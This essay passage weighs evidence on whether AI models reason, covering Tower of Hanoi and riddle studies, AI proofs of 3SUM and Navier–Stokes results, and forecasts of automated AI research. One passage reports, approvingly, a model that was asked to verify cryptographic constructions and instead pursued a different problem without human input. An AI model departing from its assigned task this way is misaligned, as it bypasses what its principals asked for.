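In June 2025 four of the same Apple researchers and two colleagues changed the size of a puzzle instead of its wording. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the best known. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked in order of size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger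 disk on a smaller one.

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, the largest disk to the third peg, and then the n − 1 disks onto the largest. The number of moves, M(n), is 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, which works out as 2ⁿ − 1. With three disks, the seven moves are small to third, medium to middle, small to middle, large to third, small to first, medium to third and small to third. Understanding this method, unlike memorising solutions, lets a person solve the puzzle with any number of disks, given enough patience.

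Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested counterparts of the first two that don't reason before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each number of disks, and a program checked every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. With reasoning switched on, Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and practically none with nine.

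As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt spelled out the solution method. They made around 100 correct moves in the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but usually went wrong by the fourth move of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings. They conclude that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

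### Which objections hold up

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days, and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen mainly objects that the test measured the ability to write out long lists of moves. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the number of moves doubles with each added disk. The last two columns of this table show the chance that a solver finishes without a mistake if it gets 99% or 99.9% of its moves right.

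| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success at 99% a move | Success at 99.9% a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |

With 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list needs only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That can't explain most of the failures, because the models typically made a wrong move early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models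 in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a limit of 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut off.

A better objection, based on the success columns, is that a sudden collapse doesn't show that a solver has stopped reasoning. Even if its reliability per move never changes, it will go from mostly succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks. Shojaee and colleagues answer that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Their better evidence is that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate would not produce on average.

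Lawsen's other objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In these puzzles, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't cross. The original paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. The researchers have since removed them, and point out that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

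Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings, but they can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there is no such routine. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model was asked for only a few moves at a time, which should have helped if length was the problem, but it still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

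Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and they are right that this makes them weak evidence of reasoning. Still, it is odd to say that a model has no general method for a puzzle when it can write one on request.

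Later models have done better on at least one of Apple's puzzles, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on it, and that the length of 3.0 Pro's thinking grows with the length of the plan. Shojaee and colleagues had found that thinking became shorter as their puzzles became too hard for the models.

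In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, a Qwen model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt fall indicates pattern matching. The table shows why that assumption is wrong for long puzzles. Their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others is better evidence of pattern matching.

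### Riddles without a trick

The egg riddle comes from a set of 30 pairs, each an original riddle and an altered version, that Fascendini and colleagues gave to nine language models. Each model answered every riddle ten times, for a total of 5,400 responses. The researchers also tested 100 people at Princeton University, who each answered three original riddles and altered versions of three others. The last column of the table shows the share of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

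| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
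| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

On average, the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, although the altered ones are easier. People did better on the altered riddles. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had treated it as a trick question in 90.8% of cases. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is about as direct a sign of retrieval as a behavioural test can give, and it is the strongest single result for the sceptics.

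Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, which makes their comparison between people and models less even than it looks. The remaining people had no remembered answer to mislead them. People who do remember an answer can be misled by it. When psychologists in 1981 asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answered two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

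Some of the altered riddles are also flawed. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the answer key accepts only four people as the answer. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers ran all nine models without their thinking modes and asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show how the models answer when they can't reason first. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to the altered ones.

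### Reasoning models and everyday logic

Training a model to reason can also create a habit that it applies in the wrong place. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues studied inferences on which textbook logic and ordinary speech disagree. For example, "You may have cake or fruit" normally implies that you may have cake, but in standard formal logic it doesn't. Conversely, classical logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 is enough to conclude that if 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside. Hardly anyone would accept that inference in conversation.

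The researchers wrote 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and asked seven models whether the conclusion follows. The four reasoning models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3.1 Think and a Qwen3 thinking model. The researchers told the other three, Llama 3.3, Olmo 3.1 Instruct and Qwen3 Instruct, to write out their steps. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers that matched everyday judgement, averaged over three runs.

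| The conclusion follows | Reasoning models | Other models, writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| In logic and in everyday speech | 100% | 99–100% |
| Only in logic | 3–23% | 25–67% |
| Only in everyday speech | 12–40% | 48–93% |
| In neither | 100% | 81–100% |

Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have a bias towards formal rules. It is harder to justify calling their answers errors, because the basic instruction was only to judge whether one statement follows from another, and a logic teacher would mark most of those answers correct. The study had no human participants, so the everyday labels come from the literature in logic and linguistics.

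The models applied a rule even where it led to an absurd conclusion, which doesn't fit the picture of a machine that repeats whatever sounds natural. They had more trouble setting the rule aside. In cases where strict logic and everyday intuition give different answers, gpt-oss-120b gave the logical answer 97% of the time when asked for it, but the everyday answer only 49% of the time when asked for that. A flexible reasoner would have followed both instructions about equally well.

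### From errors to "no reasoning"

Failing an altered problem doesn't prove that a model can't reason. Sceptics often argue that it does, because a reasoner would have solved the problem. Their conclusion follows only if a reasoner would always have solved it, and someone who understands long multiplication will still get many 20-digit products wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is knowledge of this kind, from performance, which is its use on a particular occasion and also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. An error shows a lack of competence only if nothing else explains it.

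Excusing every failure in this way would make the claim that models reason impossible to refute. Researchers can test the claim by changing the conditions without supplying the missing ability. The models that couldn't recall a reversed fact could reverse one in the prompt, so they were able to make that inference. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are mixed. Neither the written method nor shorter requests helped much, which suggests that the models couldn't reliably keep track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) describes how to distinguish this problem from choosing a bad move by making the model state both its next move and the resulting position.

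*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went furthest in changing the conditions. It points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 guarantees failure over thousands of steps. The system it describes gives each move to a fresh call of a language model and uses votes to catch errors. If single calls err independently once in 1,000 times, a majority of five calls is wrong about once in 100 million moves. That gives roughly a 99% chance of completing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system completed it without an error. The models could thus make each move correctly, but somebody else had divided up the work, which a general reasoner would have to do itself.

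The obvious next step is to retest the models on the same 30 riddle pairs and let them think before answering. Until someone does that, the results support a claim about the models' quick answers, but not about what they can work out.

People make similar errors, such as those that Studdiford and Lupyan recorded, which weakens the argument further. But these errors don't make people and models equivalent. Someone who falls for the question about Moses will usually see the mistake on hearing Noah's name, and people rarely miss that 6 − 5 leaves one egg. Failing at easy things while succeeding at hard ones is to be expected from what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence", and it makes a system hard to trust even if it can reason.

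A model's successes can be as misleading as its failures. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Kambhampati thinks the Apple paper showed the limits of this approach, and that newer models have extended those limits by learning from more examples. Mitchell's research found that models can do well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using shortcuts based on surface features. Altering the problems can show that a high score on the originals came from memory.

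### When the next model passes

An error that disappears in the next model can't have been a limit of machine learning itself. But the company may have trained the new model on that test, in which case changing another detail of the problem should bring the error back. If the model has improved more generally, it should solve the newly changed problem too.

The riddles allow a comparison of this kind because Fascendini and colleagues wrote the altered versions themselves. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score on the altered riddles rose from 47% to 86%, while the score on the originals hardly changed. Training on published riddles would have had the opposite effect. OpenAI's models show no such progress, with GPT-4.1 scoring 46% on the altered riddles and the newer GPT-5.4 scoring 43%. The tendency to give the old answer is therefore not built into language models, but newer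 models don't always improve on it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He did not present a published test to support this, and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. None of the studies of altered or enlarged problems described here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they can't show which of these failures persist in the strongest models of December 2026.

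The misapplied trick is the best-documented failure among the leading models of early 2026, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both got most of the altered riddles wrong when they had to respond at once. The group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still made mistakes in long, exact procedures. The evidence for a bias towards formal logic comes only from smaller models with downloadable weights. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group got results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

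## New results in mathematics and science

P4 denies that progress on particular tasks ever adds up to general reasoning, and Siegel supported it mainly with the record up to January 2019. Open problems in mathematics are a more severe test of it than games, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In 2026, AI systems solved 3SUM and the Navier–Stokes problem. An obscure problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper, but that isn't plausible for these two, because specialists had worked on them for decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that people suspected forgotten solutions when AI systems began to solve problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

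### Three numbers that add up to zero

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. Checking all 20 sets of three would work, but algorithms courses teach a quicker method. It puts the list in order and fixes one number, say −7, so the other two must add up to 7. It then adds the lowest and highest of the remaining numbers. The first sum, −3 + 8 = 5, is too low, so the method moves from −3 up to 1. The next, 1 + 8 = 9, is too high, so it moves from 8 down to 5. Then 1 + 5 = 6 is too low, so it moves from 1 up to 2 and finds 2 + 5 = 7. In a list of n numbers, each fixed number takes at most about n steps, so the whole search takes about n² steps.

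*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that solves 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers sum to zero, in about n^1.9992 steps. For decades researchers had made only slight improvements on n², and many had come to assume that no method could bring the exponent below 2. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

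An Anthropic employee had told an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem. The model instead developed a faster algorithm for the problem, writing 16 million tokens without human input. The two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened the result. Afterwards, an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a program confirms that every step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

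The algorithm depends on reductions, which turn one problem into another. Researchers had already reduced 3SUM to a problem about multiplying two tables of numbers. Table X has N rows and D columns, table Y has D rows and N columns, and D is far smaller than N. Each entry of the product combines a row of X with a column of Y, and 3SUM requires at most N²/√D of the N² entries. Computing those one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while the fast methods that compute the whole product take slightly more than N². Claude's algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063. It starts from a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm skips every piece that leads only to entries that 3SUM doesn't require.

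The practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², and the simplest version of the theorem requires at least 69 billion rows even when D is 4. The theoretical gain is large, because reductions connect 3SUM and the shortest-route problem to many others. Researchers had built most of those reductions to argue that the other problems were hard, but many of the reductions now yield faster algorithms.

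### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right are the effects of pressure p, of internal friction with strength ν, and of an outside force f. A second equation keeps the fluid from being compressible. The unsolved question was whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed can become infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

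OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force is smooth. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it spins faster. A simplified calculation shows why this needn't take infinite energy. If a round core halves its radius while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves. If the first stage takes a second and each later stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into two seconds.

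The hard part is making the fluid do this by its own motion, without an infinite push from f. As the speed grows, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction grow too, and they must cancel precisely enough that the remainder, which f supplies, stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that reaches infinite speed, but the combined force was not smooth.

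OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes problem to groups of agents. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, about 100 agents settled a similar question for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to put it into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives told reporters the effort cost millions of dollars.

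Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had just solved a version of the Euler problem with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, but that OpenAI says its Euler proof used a totally different one. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. The dispute matters less for P4 than for who deserves credit, since AI models did much of the work on both sides and no published paper contained the step to a smooth force.

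### How often the systems succeed

Famous successes can mislead if nobody counts the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each result had cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

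A small test in February had avoided this difficulty. Eleven mathematicians set ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work, which had never appeared on the internet, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five. The mathematicians had already solved the problems themselves, though, so the test was of finding proofs, not settling open questions.

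OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 has both open problems and a count. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown:

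| | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 63% |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Solved by a counterexample | 21% |

The full solutions make up about 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. They estimate that a result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of agents like the one used on Navier–Stokes.

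A rate of 9% would be very low for a truck classifier, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. The rate also depends heavily on which problems were listed, and OpenAI's previous announcement had given 45%, so it isn't the chance that the model will solve a randomly chosen open problem. Still, it seems safe to say that no mathematician could make progress on 372 of 4,000 open problems from across mathematics, most of them at the first request. That breadth is harder to explain under P4 than the single success with Navier–Stokes, for which OpenAI used so much computation and human guidance.

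Success rates in biology mean something different, because a laboratory has to make and test each design. Suppose that 11% of the proteins an AI system designs bind to the molecules they are meant to target. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps are slower and more expensive to test.

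### Who chooses the questions

One reply to these results is that people did the important part by choosing the problems. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, compares proof to arithmetic and solving equations, which mathematicians once did by hand. Machines took over those tasks, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting ones. Ord thinks the deeper work of asking good questions and inventing new fields would remain even if machines took over proof completely.

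More possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach an interesting one by working through them in order. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. Ord also points out that four-dimensional geometry needed no advanced preparation. Someone could have explained the idea to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of it for another two thousand years.

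Ord tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds only one. This counts the information correctly but measures effort poorly, because someone who guesses "yes" also supplies one bit. Ord counts differently when a question asks for a proof, since the solver has to supply all the information in the proof. The Navier–Stokes problem asked for a proof, and that proof is far longer than the problem's statement.

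The discovery of the 3SUM algorithm is some evidence that a model can find a better question than the one it was given. The employee asked for improvements to certain constructions, and the model attacked the assumption they relied on. But this is natural to try when checking a security scheme, and people had already studied the assumption's field thoroughly. Ord wrote in August, before this result and the Navier–Stokes proof, that there was very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask powerful questions, and one unplanned success doesn't change that much.

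The objection doesn't rescue P4, because a doctoral student who solves a problem posed by a supervisor has still reasoned, even though the supervisor chose the problem well. Patel turns Ord's point around by observing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask profound questions. That ability does matter for superintelligence, since a system that greatly exceeds the best mathematicians would have to exceed those who open new fields. Training it may be slow. Nobody has a good test for the quality of a question, and Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed in an interview how a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify.

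### Checked proofs and borrowed methods

Sceptics can also point out that mathematics is unusually favourable to machines because a program can check a proof. This helps to explain why training works so well there, but a checker can't supply the proof. In both the 3SUM and Navier–Stokes cases, the Lean version came after the argument was complete, so the models did not simply try things until Lean accepted one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. The objection is therefore more about whether these systems could reason in fields without a reliable check than about whether they reason at all.

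Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. This is evidence against what some people suspect, that machines mostly find counterexamples, which require only a single case and can be found by luck. Patel grants, however, that there has been more progress on problems that a counterexample can settle.

The criticism that the methods are old is better supported. The Navier–Stokes proof draws heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the heroes of the story. The 3SUM algorithm combines an identity that Schönhage published in 1981, Coppersmith's method of 1982, and reductions that specialists developed over many years. Claude's own contribution was to see that one could prune the method and still keep the computation in the remaining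 branches low.

The combination was not obvious, though. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, leading experts on matrix multiplication, had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Schönhage's identity worked because it has a sparse structure that most of the alternatives lack. A system that answered new cases by their similarity to old ones would have had no basis for choosing it, because no earlier example showed anyone pruning it successfully. If most published mathematics counts as reasoning, so does recombination of this kind. Sceptics can still argue that recombination has limits and could not produce the inventions Ord admires.

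### Ten billion billion curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank provides some evidence of such a limit. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, one solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent to the curve at that point crosses the curve again at x = 129/100, which gives another solution, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the solutions, which is 1 for this curve. Nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank.

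Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set the challenge of finding an elliptic curve of rank at least 30, one above the 2024 record. Epoch AI hoped that an AI system would need a useful new idea to succeed. In August 2026 Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, and other searchers have since found three of rank at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, estimates that he and others have examined about 10 billion billion curves. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the record curves, saw no hint that anyone has a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks.

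Epoch AI chose a benchmark problem that seemed to require a new idea, but an enormous search was enough to solve it. Solving an open problem therefore isn't always evidence of deep reasoning, and each result needs to be examined separately. The search wasn't purely mechanical, since Li found several further surfaces that work as well as Elkies's. The result also doesn't show that AI systems can't have ideas, because no mathematician has had the missing one either. The 3SUM algorithm is much stronger evidence of deep reasoning than the rank records are.

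### From mathematics to AI research

Success in mathematics would matter far more if it carried over to AI research, because better research systems could then improve AI at everything else. Patel became convinced of this in autumn 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

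The argument begins with a difference between mathematics and AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding and new theories it brings, so working through a list of conjectures misses much of the purpose. AI companies mainly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. They can test a method by measuring the trained model's loss on text it didn't see in training. If a change to the method lowers the loss from 2.31 to 2.28 with the same amount of computation, it is an improvement by that measure, and a program can record it. Patel thinks this work benefits from what AI already does well in mathematics, which is persisting and combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

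Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that AI speeds up research, but not that it can run research alone. AI could lead a quarter of the work and still leave the most difficult quarter to people for a long time.

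One objection is that held-out loss isn't the same as general ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that other measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images of all kinds.

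That history is the best support for the carry-over, and it contradicts the wide version of P4, on which progress at many separate tasks never produces anything general. But the next improvement may not spread as far. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His forecast depends on a year of automated research bringing as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

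Whether research accelerates that much depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Suppose the first doubling of research efficiency takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings will fit within 24 months, until some physical limit intervenes. If each takes one and a half times as long, the fourth alone takes more than three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there isn't enough evidence for the first pattern, especially if the supply of computing power and real-world data stays fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives such a runaway process a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Ord had told Wiblin in July, before the autumn's results, that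 self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't rule one out.

### Where feedback is slow

Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI's success in mathematics does not show that it will succeed in other fields. He points out that AI has transformed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, which all offer plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right answers. He contrasts these with cancer research, which requires experiments on living bodies that can take years. Kelly raised the same limit against the belief that intelligence alone solves problems.

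Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Mukunda cites, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of thinking and seven of trials, a machine that thinks instantly cuts the total to seven years. That makes the project about 1.4 times as fast, no matter how intelligent the machine is. Mukunda's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The famous scientists at Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of its cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

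Mukunda also expects diminishing returns within research itself. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to a study he cites by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade. The objection is weaker against Patel's first step, because much AI research has the quick, clear feedback that Mukunda says intelligence needs. Large training runs are an exception because they are slow and expensive, and results from small experiments don't always hold at full scale.

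The answer also depends on whether "superintelligence" refers to what a system can work out or to what it can bring about. A system could reason better than any oncologist and still have to wait seven years for a trial. Mukunda's bottlenecks would delay its effects on the world without making it less intelligent. They would limit its intelligence only if it needed the results of such trials to learn the field, which is plausible for medicine and much less so for mathematics.

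The forecasters disagree most sharply about 2027. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

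## Causes, explanations and meaning: what data are said not to supply

Siegel supported P4, the premise that progress on particular tasks never adds up to general reasoning, mainly by citing AI's record so far, which new results can make out of date. Philosophers and some computer scientists have offered arguments that don't depend on that record, and most have the same form. A machine learns from one kind of data, such as recorded observations or written words, but some ability, such as knowing what causes what, depends on another kind of information. So no amount of that data will produce the ability.

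An argument that a machine can't learn causes, explanations or meaning from its data depends partly on whether the machine has only the kind of data the argument assumes, and whether those data contain more than they seem to. It also depends on what the machine is supposed to lack, because a machine that outperformed people without understanding anything would still be a superintelligence. And if people acquire the ability from the same kind of data, the argument would rule it out for them too, unless they have some further source that machines can't have.

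### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, worked out much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. He sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate with examples like these:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does X tell me about Y? | What does this symptom reveal about the disease? |
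| Doing | What happens to Y if I do X? | Will my headache go if I take an aspirin? |
| Imagining | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that Y = 1 among cases where X happened to be 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y = 1 when someone intervenes to set X to 1. These probabilities can differ even in a very simple system.

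Suppose two lamps, X and Y, hang in a locked room with a window. Someone looks in 1,000 times and finds both lamps on about 500 times, both off about 500 times, and never one on without the other. At least three ways of wiring the room fit this record. A random switch might control X, which in turn switches Y. The switch might instead control Y, which in turn switches X. Or a hidden switch might control both lamps, with neither lamp affecting the other.

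| Wiring | Both on, seen through the window | Only one on | Y on, after someone forces X on | X on, after someone forces Y on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Hidden switch causes both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A million more looks through the window wouldn't help, because all three wirings would produce the same record. Someone who could enter the room and force each lamp on a few times would soon know which wiring was the real one.

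Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which a drug appears to help patients but would lower survival if everyone had to take it. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so most of the patients who take it are ones it helps.

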